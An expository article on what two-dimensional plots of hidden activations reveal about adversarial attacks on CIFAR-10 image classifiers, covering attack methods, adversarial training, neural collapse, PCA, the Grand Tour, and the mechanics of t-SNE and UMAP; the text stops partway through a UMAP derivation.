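# Two-dimensional plots of adversarial examples in CIFAR-10 networks: what they reveal and where they mislead

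## CIFAR-10, adversarial attacks and hidden activations

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to this weakness in a 2014 paper, and much research on attacks and defences has followed. To study what an attack does inside the network, some researchers compare the hidden activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, for the original and attacked images. A single layer produces hundreds or thousands of these numbers per image, so the researchers reduce them to two and plot each image as a point.

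Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark that Alex Krizhevsky described in a 2009 technical report. It has 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so they give attack sizes as fractions such as 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than eight of the original intensity levels.

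### How the attacks work

An attacker starts with a clean image $x$ that the network correctly assigns to its true class $y$, and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network assign $x+\delta$ to any other class (an untargeted attack) or to one chosen wrong class (a targeted attack). A perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, which can be measured as the largest change to any single value (the $L_\infty$ norm) or as the Euclidean length of the whole change (the $L_2$ norm). The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$. The first is looser when measured by $L_2$ length, since shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget.

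The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015. Let $J(x,y)$ be the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that grows as the network gives less probability to the true class. For small changes, $J(x+\delta,y) \approx J(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x,y)$. If each entry of $\delta$ must stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the right-hand side is largest when every entry uses its full allowance, in the direction of the matching entry of the gradient:

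$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

This costs one gradient computation. But the linear approximation gets worse with distance from $x$, so an attacker does better to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each. The basic iterative method (BIM) does this with a step size $\alpha$, and clips the result after each step so that it stays within $\epsilon$ of the clean image:

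$$x_t = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_{t-1},y))\right), \quad x_0 = x$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has nearly the same update. Its general form replaces the clipping with a projection $\Pi_S$ onto the set $S$ of perturbations that the budget allows:

$$\delta_t = \Pi_S\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(x+\delta_{t-1},y))\right)$$

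The attack's starting point varies between papers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, start from a random perturbation within the budget. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, start from the clean image, which makes PGD and BIM the same procedure under an $L_\infty$ budget. For a targeted attack, they compute the loss for the target class and subtract the step instead of adding it.

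Both methods leave the step size $\alpha$ to the user, and a poor choice can make an attack fail against a network that a better-tuned one would break. Auto-PGD (APGD), by Croce and Hein, removes that choice by lowering the step size automatically, according to how the optimisation is going. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) ran APGD for 100 iterations against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, and accuracy fell to nearly zero under both usual budgets. They used it with cross-entropy loss and with the difference of logits ratio, a loss that does not change when all the network's class scores shift or scale together.

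The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) poses a different problem. It has no fixed budget to spend, and it treats the size of the change as the thing to minimise:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

Here the function $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds, $c$ is a positive constant, and $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. A small $c$ puts most of the weight on keeping $\delta$ small, so the attack runs a binary search for the smallest $c$ that still makes it succeed.

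The formulas for FGSM, BIM, PGD and APGD have no condition for stopping once the class has changed. FGSM takes its full step regardless, and the iterated attacks keep raising the loss until their iterations run out, which tends to move an image well into the region of a wrong class. CW minimises a term that grows with distance, so it tends to stop just across the decision boundary. This difference matters a great deal for the plots, because two attacks can both fool a network on almost every image and still leave the activations in quite different places.

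In *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) attacked the 9,276 CIFAR-10 test images that their network classified correctly. FGSM with a budget of 3/255 fooled the network on 82.8% of them, and BIM, with the same budget and ten steps of 1/255, fooled it on 99.5%. BIM can reach the budget's limit on any pixel value in three steps, so most of its steps rearrange the change to raise the loss further. CW, set to minimise the $L_2$ norm, succeeded on every image, but its changes were so small that rounding the pixels to whole intensity levels essentially undid the attack. Steinberg and Munro therefore rounded the FGSM and BIM images but not the CW images. They did not use the pixel-by-pixel search that Carlini and Wagner had proposed to repair the damage from rounding, so the CW points belong to images that an ordinary 24-bit image file could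 not store exactly.

### Success rate, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Those percentages are attack success rates: the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes to be misclassified. Robust accuracy counts something else, the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so ordinary errors lower it too. The two are easy to convert when the attacker leaves already misclassified images alone:

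$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Steinberg and Munro's network had a clean accuracy of 92.76%, so its robust accuracy under their FGSM attack was about 16%.

Neither number is very informative unless the attack and the budget are also given. Robust accuracy measured with one attack is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack, so many papers report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two forms of APGD. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of PGD usually give a robust accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does, and that PGD takes much less computation.

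The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on attacked images. As an optimisation problem it has an attack nested inside ordinary training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation finds a damaging perturbation for the current network $f_\theta$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network classifies the attacked image correctly. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the maximum. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of size 2/255, and they estimate that a training iteration with this attack takes nine times as much compute as a regular one. They also use TRADES, a variant whose loss has one term for accuracy on the clean image and another that penalises any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images.

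Adversarial training still works only partly after years of effort. In late 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.87% on the leaderboard of RobustBench, which tracks defences using AutoAttack. A normally trained network on the same list had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues now leads with 73.71%. Reaching that accuracy took 300 million synthetic training images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

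The best figure at 8/255 that has so far held up on RobustBench is the Bartoldson network's 73.71%, though higher figures exist. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a comparison of published robust models, names a version of that network with an added operator called MeanSparse as the most robust. This version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second because a variant of APGD that works around the operator when computing gradients lowers its score to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) reports 76.4% after replacing the last step of the Bartoldson network with one based on distances to class prototypes. The change did help, since the unmodified network scored 74.1% in the same test. But Wang measured both figures with a purpose-built set of attacks, under which even the unmodified network scores slightly higher than on RobustBench, so the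 76.4% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's figures.

Few of the networks in published plots come close to that extreme. Across 98 CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel reports an average robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255, with clean accuracy 7.59 points below that of comparable normally trained networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a small network, a ResNet-18 trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training.

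Robust accuracy may also level off near 90% however much computing power goes into training, according to an extrapolation by Bartoldson and colleagues from their own training runs. In a small study, they found that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. These attacks targeted a robust network, and attacks on undefended networks are generally much less visible to people. Still, when a plot shows an attacked "horse" from an adversarially trained network among the dogs, it is worth checking whether the image still looks like a horse.

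### The penultimate layer

Steinberg and Munro's network is a version of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer design, and has about 11 million adjustable weights. An image enters as 3,072 numbers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and these intermediate results are the hidden activations. The early layers produce more activations than the image has pixel values. In the standard CIFAR-10 version, the first layer produces 64 filtered copies of the image, or 65,536 numbers. The last convolutional stage produces 512 grids of 4 by 4, and the network then averages each grid into a single number.

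The resulting 512 numbers, $h$, form the penultimate layer, which most plots show. A final linear step computes ten class scores, $s = Wh + b$, where $W$ is a 10 by 512 matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of ten constants. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

Researchers like this layer for the simplicity of that last step. The network prefers class $i$ to class $j$ exactly when

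$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot h + b_i - b_j > 0$$

where $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for class $i$. The border between any two classes is therefore flat, whatever convoluted shape it has among the images themselves. An attack on the image succeeds by moving $h$ across one of these borders. The differences between ten rows of weights span at most nine directions, so the answer depends on at most nine combinations of the 512 numbers, and $h$ can move along the remaining 503 directions without changing it. Nine is far fewer than 512, but it is still more than the two that a plot has room for.

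Training also tends to arrange the activations in a regular pattern. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues reported that if training continues well after the network stops making errors on its training images, the activations of each class gather ever more tightly around their average vector, the class mean. They named this tendency neural collapse. The class means also spread out evenly. Once the overall mean is subtracted, they approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

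For CIFAR-10, the cosine between any two centred class means is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees. When the classes are of equal size, the ten centred means add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine $q$, the squared length of their sum is $10 + 90q$, and setting this to zero gives $q = -1/9$. This is the lowest cosine that every pair among ten vectors can share. As the means approach this arrangement, each row of $W$ also lines up with its class mean, and the network comes to predict the class whose mean is nearest to $h$.

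Real networks approach this limit to different degrees. Su and colleagues trained for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) to get close to it before studying how attacks affect the arrangement, while Steinberg and Munro stopped at 100. The definition also concerns training images, whereas most plots show test images, which scatter more. Even in the ideal case, a two-dimensional plot would distort the arrangement, because a plane can hold at most three points at equal distances from one another, and here there are ten.

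### From activations to a plot

The first step in making such a plot is choosing the images. Steinberg and Munro used every test image that their network classified correctly, while Valentim and colleagues drew random halves of the test set and attacked the correctly classified images in each. The plot also depends on whether failed attacks are kept with the successful ones. After FGSM, Steinberg and Munro's network still classified about 1,600 of the 9,276 attacked images correctly, and a plot of all the attacked images would mix these with the adversarial examples that fooled the network.

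The researcher next runs the attack, feeds the clean and attacked images through the same network and records the activations at the chosen layer. For the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, this gives a table with one row per image and 512 columns. The researcher then reduces the columns to two, using either a linear projection such as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, or a neighbour embedding such as t-SNE or UMAP, which places points so that near neighbours stay near. The researcher also has to decide whether to fit the reduction to the clean and attacked activations together, or to fit it to the clean ones and add the attacked ones afterwards.

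Two plots with identical points can give opposite impressions if one is coloured by true class and the other by predicted class. The choice affects only the attacked images, because the two classes are the same for clean images that the network gets right. Suppose the network classifies an attacked airplane as a ship, and its point lies among the ships. If the colours show true classes, the point stands out and the reader can see where the attack has sent the airplanes. With predicted classes, it has the same colour as the ships around it, which shows that its position agrees with the network's decision. A completely successful attack can then produce ten clusters of one colour each, and a reader who takes the colours for true classes will conclude that the attack did nothing.

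## Flat projections: principal components and chosen planes

The simplest way to reduce 512 activations to two coordinates is to project them onto a plane, as a lamp casts an object's shadow on a wall. The result depends on how the plane is tilted, and 512 dimensions allow countless tilts. PCA picks the plane on which the points are most spread out. Other methods choose a plane to suit a particular question, or move through many planes in turn.

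### How PCA works

Let $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ be the activation vectors of $n$ images. PCA first centres them by subtracting their mean, $\bar h$. It then computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of activations varies together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it. PCA keeps the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, $u_1$ and $u_2$, at unit length. An image with activations $h$ then goes at the point

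$$z = \big(u_1 \cdot (h - \bar h),\; u_2 \cdot (h - \bar h)\big)$$

The two largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all 512 give the share of the variance that the plot keeps.

This rule places every image in the same way. If an attack changes the activations by $\Delta h$, the point moves by $(u_1 \cdot \Delta h, u_2 \cdot \Delta h)$, regardless of where it started or what else is in the plot. A researcher can therefore fit the plane to clean images and add the attacked ones later without moving the clean points. Steinberg and Munro point out that this makes it easier to compare several attacks against the same background. They also fitted PCA to clean and attacked activations together, in which case the variance added by the attack can tilt the plane. Including the attacked activations made little difference to PCA's POP-2 score, which is the share of attacked points whose nearest clean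 point has the class the network predicted. The score was at most 41% either way.

A projection also cannot make any distance grow. For two images whose activations differ by $\Delta$, the squared distance in the plot is

$$(u_1 \cdot \Delta)^2 + (u_2 \cdot \Delta)^2 \le \|\Delta\|^2$$

because the full squared distance also includes the differences along the other 510 perpendicular directions. So if an attacked image lands far from its clean version, the attack really did move the activations at least that far. If the two land close together, the move may have been small, or it may have run mostly along directions that the plot leaves out. (Some researchers first rescale each activation to have the same variance, and then the guarantee applies to the rescaled values.)

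### Ten equally spaced classes in a plane

How much a plane leaves out is easy to calculate for an idealised network. Suppose that neural collapse is complete, so that every image sits exactly at its class mean, and that the ten centred class means $m_1, \ldots, m_{10}$ have length 1 and a cosine of $-1/9$ between any two. All the variance is then between classes, and the covariance matrix is the one that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, call the between-class covariance:

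$$\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=1}^{10} m_c m_c^\top$$

The covariance matrix of the class means has nonzero eigenvalues equal to one tenth of those of the 10 by 10 table of dot products between the means. That table has 1 on the diagonal and $-1/9$ everywhere else, so it equals $\frac{10}{9}I - \frac{1}{9}J$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is all ones. Its eigenvalues are 10/9, nine times, and 0, once. The class means therefore span nine dimensions, with a variance of 1/9 in each. Every plane within that span keeps 2/9 of the between-class variance, or about 22%, so all such planes are equally good by the PCA criterion. In a real network, small departures from the ideal determine which plane PCA returns.

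The true distance between any two of these class means is $\sqrt{20/9}$, or about 1.49. In one possible plane, the ten means form a regular ten-sided figure. An attack that moves an image from one mean to a neighbouring one then appears at 20% of its true length, and an attack that moves it to the opposite mean appears at 63%. Both attacks move the image equally far, but a reader could easily conclude that the second moved it much farther. If the plane is instead perpendicular to the line between two class means, both means project to the same point, and an attack that takes an image from one to the other does not appear to move it at all.

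Near misses of this kind are common. For a random plane within the nine dimensions, the chance that a given pair of classes appears at less than a tenth of its true distance is $1 - 0.99^{3.5}$, or about 3.5%. With 45 pairs of classes, a plot contains about 1.6 such pairs on average. Real classes also scatter around their means, so two classes that land this close together will usually overlap in the plot, even if they are far apart in the activations.

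Clean images can still separate quite well in a PCA plot. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-18 with 92.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They projected the output of each of its eight blocks onto the leading principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the result. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach about 83% accuracy, which is 90% of the network's own. In the early blocks, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept improving up to about 100 components.

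Harley and colleagues found that the components needed in the second half of the network held only 20% to 40% of the variance. This roughly matches the idealised calculation, in which two of nine equal directions hold 22% and three hold 33%. It also fits their explanation that the later blocks are close to neural collapse. If the clusters are tight enough, a classifier can tell them apart even when the distances between them are badly distorted. But measuring how far an attack moved an image requires the right distances, and good accuracy on clean images does not guarantee them.

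### Planes through chosen classes

If the question is about particular classes, a researcher can choose the plane to suit them. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, pick three classes and take the plane through their templates, which are the rows of final-layer weights, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. They then project the penultimate activations of images from those three classes onto it. The word "template" comes from the identity

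$$\|h - w_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,h \cdot w_k + \|w_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes, so a high score for class $k$ means that $h$ is close to $w_k$. (Müller and colleagues treat the bias as one more weight, with a constant activation of 1.)

"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" studies a training method that replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with something slightly lower. With a smoothing setting of 0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. The CIFAR-10 plots show airplanes, automobiles and birds, as represented by AlexNet, an older network design. Ordinary training gave broad clusters, and label smoothing gave much tighter ones at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy was 86.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with label smoothing, so the tighter clusters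 did not indicate better classification.

This plane has an advantage for studying attacks. The difference between the network's scores for any two of the three classes depends on $(w_i - w_j) \cdot h$, and the direction $w_i - w_j$ lies in the plane. The borders between the three classes therefore appear as exact straight lines, and a point's position shows which of the three the network scores highest.

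But the plot contains almost nothing about the other seven. In the idealised network, the templates line up with the class means, and for any fourth class $k$,

$$m_k \cdot (m_1 - m_2) = -\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} = 0$$

The same holds for the other sides of the triangle, so all seven remaining classes land on a single point at its centre. If an attack turns an airplane into a ship, the image moves to this point in the plane for airplane, automobile and bird. The network may be entirely confident that the image is a ship, but the plot makes it look undecided between the three chosen classes. If an attack turns a ship into a truck, the point does not move. Müller and colleagues did not have this problem because they plotted clean images from the three chosen classes. With untargeted attacks, the plot needs at least a count of the images that went to a class outside those three.

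The choice of three classes also affects how typical the picture is. On ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, Müller and colleagues plotted two breeds of poodle with a fish, the tench. The two poodle clusters lay close together with ordinary training and formed an arc with label smoothing. Plots of three unrelated classes looked similar to those from CIFAR-10.

### Networks with a two-unit hidden layer

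Another option is to build the network with only two units in its penultimate layer. Their activations can then serve directly as coordinates, so the plot loses no information from that layer. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016) did this for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They noted that test accuracy was lower than in their main experiments because the network had only two features.

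The narrow layer also limits how the classes can be arranged. According to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026), the usual equal spacing, with every pair of classes the same distance apart, is possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions, so ten classes need at least nine units. In *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a two-unit layer on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2 and on all ten digits. The three classes came close to equal spacing, while the ten spread out evenly around a circle.

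Neighbouring classes on that circle are 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees for every pair in the ideal nine-dimensional arrangement. The plot can look like a PCA plot in which the ten class means of a wider network happen to form a ring. Neighbouring classes are close together in the two-unit network, but in the wider one they only look close because of the projection.

Squeezing the classes together can itself make a network easier to attack. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so that the directions for different concepts cannot all be perpendicular. Their simplest network has a linear hidden layer, $h = W_e x$, and each input value is evidence for one class. To raise the score of class $k$ over class $j$ as much as possible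 with a change of limited $L_2$ length, the best perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

In their trained networks, this changes the evidence for class $i$ roughly in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. If the classes are equally spaced, the product is zero for every class other than $j$ and $k$, so the attack has to change the evidence for those two. In a two-unit layer the product is rarely zero, so evidence for unrelated classes also pushes the image towards the border, and many small changes can add up to a wrong answer.

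Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula against PGD. With six classes and two hidden units, PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with 0.00 for random perturbations. With 90 classes and 30 units, the similarity was still 0.92. They also found the predicted structure in vision transformers that had a narrow layer before the class scores and were trained on CIFAR-10 and other benchmarks. They do not argue that crowding is the only cause of adversarial examples. I would not use a two-unit plot to judge how vulnerable a 512-unit network is, because the narrow layer may be part of why the attack works.

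Papers do not always make clear which kind of plot they contain. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) shows a clean and an attacked CIFAR-10 image under the label "2D penultimate layer activations", but the caption does not specify whether the layer had two units or the values came from a projection.

### The Grand Tour

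If no single plane is good enough, one can look at many. The Grand Tour, which Daniel Asimov introduced in 1985, slowly rotates the points in their original space and projects them onto the screen, producing an animation that eventually comes close to every possible flat view. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) applied it to small networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They preferred it to PCA because the network's output probabilities vary by similar amounts in many directions, so the first two principal components are not much better than the third. This matches the calculation above.

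They took 89 MNIST images of the digit 8 and perturbed them step by step, using the fast gradient sign method, until the network classified them all as 0. In the space of output probabilities, each image's point moved from the corner for 8 to the corner for 0. Some points made a detour near the centre, and their images tended to look noisier.

One layer earlier, in the class scores, the same images stopped near the border between the two classes and formed a flat sheet separate from the genuine zeros. Both views can be right because the final step exaggerates differences in score. With only two classes in contention, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%, while a genuine zero may have a much larger lead. A plot of the probabilities alone would have made the fake zeros look much more like real ones than they were. However, this was one targeted attack on handwritten digits, and the article's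 CIFAR-10 views deal with training and confusion between classes such as cats and dogs.

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger favour linear methods because they argue that the size of a change in the picture should reflect the size of the change in the data. They tested this on an MNIST network that learned to recognise the digit 1 only at epoch 14 and the digit 7 only at epoch 21. In a suitable linear projection, the points for each digit visibly moved when the network learned to recognise it. In t-SNE and UMAP maps, nearly everything moved between epochs, because each point's position depends on all the other points, and the real change was hard to find. These maps also kept changing substantially after epoch 30, when the network had begun to stabilise.

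This comparison somewhat favours the linear method, since the authors knew which digits to look for. Their software lets users set up a projection by dragging the axes, and they found several of their clearest views this way. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP make better use of two dimensions for finding clusters, and they suggest first reducing the data to a moderate number of dimensions with a nonlinear method, then touring the result. Two of them, Li and Scheidegger, later built a tool for comparing the layers of larger networks, described in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021). *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, uses t-SNE to plot CIFAR-10 activations, partly because of its record of keeping neighbours and clusters together.

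## How t-SNE and UMAP place points

A flat projection has to shrink many of the distances between ten classes. Neighbour embeddings are designed mainly to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours in the full activations, rather than to preserve most distances. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that this often works better than trying to preserve every distance, because distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar to one another and a plane cannot reproduce them usefully.

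The two most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, both work in two stages. The first stage turns the distances between activations into a table of weights, which are large for close neighbours and tiny or zero for other pairs. The second stage puts one point per image on the plane and moves the points in small steps until their positions match the table as well as possible. Neither method normally uses the class labels, which only determine the colours of the points.

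### Affinities between activations

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, calls these weights affinities. For images $i$ and $j$ with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, the affinity of $j$ as seen from $i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|h_i - h_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The numerator is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of width $\sigma_i$ centred on $h_i$. The denominator makes point $i$'s affinities to the other points add up to 1.

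For example, a point might have only three neighbours, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and a width that makes the numerator $\exp(-d^2)$. The three numerators are then 0.368, 0.018 and 0.0001, and dividing by their sum gives affinities of about 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. The third neighbour is three times as far away as the first, but its affinity is only about one three-thousandth as large. Moving it ten times farther away would change the other two affinities by at most 0.0003.

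The user does not set the widths directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width at each point that produces it:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the affinities in bits. If a point gives equal weight to 30 neighbours and none to the rest, its perplexity is 30, so perplexity is a smooth count of neighbours. In the example, the perplexity is about 1.2 because nearly all the weight is on one neighbour. Raising it to 2 requires a wider curve, roughly $\exp(-0.375\,d^2)$, which changes the affinities to 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04.

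Since each point has its own width, the curve is narrow where activations are dense and wide where they are sparse. If an attack multiplies the distance from an image's activations to every other point by ten, the search returns a width ten times larger, and the affinities computed from that image do not change. The affinities therefore show which points are relatively close to the image, but not how far away they are.

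The affinity of $j$ seen from $i$ generally differs from that of $i$ seen from $j$, so t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points, $n$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The $p_{ij}$ sum to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this form to handle outliers. The affinities computed from the other points to an outlier are all close to zero. If the loss used only those, the outlier's position on the map would hardly affect it, and the outlier could end up almost anywhere. Averaging them with the affinities computed from the outlier itself guarantees that the outlier's $p_{ij}$ sum to at least $1/(2n)$. An attacked image that is far from all the others in the activations therefore still gets a definite place near some of them on the map.

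### Moving the points on the plane

In the second stage, t-SNE gives each image a position $z_i$ on the plane and computes affinities between the positions, with a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|z_i - z_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|z_k - z_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve comes from Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". It falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian, and the method uses it because a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space. Doubling the radius multiplies a ball's volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, but a disc's area by only four. A plane that keeps close neighbours at their proper distances therefore has far too little space for all the points at moderate distances. An earlier version of the method used Gaussian curves in both the original space and the plane, and many small attractions to these points pulled everything together in the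 middle and closed the gaps between clusters.

The slower curve lets moderate distances stretch. Ignoring the normalising sums, for $1/(1+d^2)$ to equal the values that the Gaussian gave the three neighbours, the neighbour at distance 1 would have to move to 1.3, the one at distance 2 to 7.3, and the one at distance 3 to 90. Real maps do not contain such extreme distances, because many other points also push and pull. But moderate distances still stretch, which is one reason t-SNE maps tend to have wide white gaps between clusters.

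The algorithm then looks for positions that make the $q_{ij}$ resemble the $p_{ij}$. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE penalizes separating true neighbours more than placing unrelated images together. If a pair has $p = 0.1$ but its positions give only $q = 0.01$, its term in the loss is $0.1 \ln 10$, or 0.23. If the values are swapped, so that the map puts two unrelated images close together, the term is $-0.023$. This second error still raises the total loss, because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1 and the pair takes some of that total away from true neighbours, but the increase is usually small. The map can therefore place an attacked image beside a cluster it has little to do with and incur only a small penalty.

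To reduce $C$, the algorithm uses gradient descent, moving every point a little in the direction opposite to

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(z_i - z_j)(1 + \|z_i - z_j\|^2)^{-1}$$

Each term acts like a spring between two points. The spring pulls them together if their affinity is larger in the activations than on the map, and pushes them apart if it is smaller. The sum runs over every other point, so Steinberg and Munro's 9,276 clean images and their attacked versions make about 172 million pairs. To reduce the computation, modern implementations compute the attraction only between near neighbours and approximate the repulsion.

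The points start in a tiny cloud, and for the first steps the algorithm multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and later implementations commonly use 12 for the first 250. Since the $q_{ij}$ still add up to 1, they cannot match the enlarged $p_{ij}$, so the optimisation mainly fits the largest ones. Clusters contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, and whole clumps can then move past one another before the map settles.

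### What UMAP does differently

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology and category theory, but they also describe it as a computation on a graph, which is much easier to follow. UMAP first finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point and ignores all other pairs. It then gives the link from $i$ to its neighbour $j$ the weight

$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(h_i, h_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

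where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm picks $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the $k$ links add up to $\log_2 k$. With the three neighbours from before, at distances 1, 2 and 3, $\rho_i$ is 1 and the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Under t-SNE the third neighbour had almost no weight, but here it still has a substantial one.

UMAP always gives the link between an image and its nearest neighbour the maximum weight of 1, even if an attack has moved the image's activations far from all others.

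UMAP merges the two directions by $w_{ij} = w_{i \to j} + w_{j \to i} - w_{i \to j} w_{j \to i}$, which is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists if the weights are their probabilities. On the plane, the similarity of two points is $v_{ij} = (1 + a\|z_i - z_j\|^{2b})^{-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on a setting called min-dist that controls how tightly points may pack. The published loss, apart from a constant, is a cross-entropy:

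$$L = -\sum_{i<j} \big[\, w_{ij} \log v_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log(1 - v_{ij}) \,\big]$$

This loss treats each pair of points as a separate yes-or-no question about whether they are neighbours. Its first term pulls linked points together, and its second pushes unlinked points apart. Unlike t-SNE's affinities, the $v_{ij}$ do not have to sum to 1.

Almost all pairs are unlinked, so computing the second term in full would be slow. UMAP uses negative sampling instead. It picks a link with probability equal to its weight and pulls the two ends together. It then draws random points (five by default) and pushes one end of the link away from them.

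Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that this shortcut changes what the algorithm optimises. They calculated the average effect of the sampling and found that the weight on repulsion is not $1 - w_{ij}$, which is close to 1 for most pairs, but

$$\frac{(d_i + d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of random points per link and $d_i$ is the total weight of the links at $i$, usually close to $\log_2 k$. For a map of 18,552 points with $k = 15$ and $m = 5$, the repulsion weight is about 0.001. The standard procedure does not minimise any single loss, because it pushes only one point of each random pair. Damrich and Hamprecht derived their loss for a version that pushes both points, and its maps looked much the same as the standard ones.

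With so little repulsion, the similarity that minimises the loss for a pair is

$$v^*_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + (d_i + d_j)m/2n}$$

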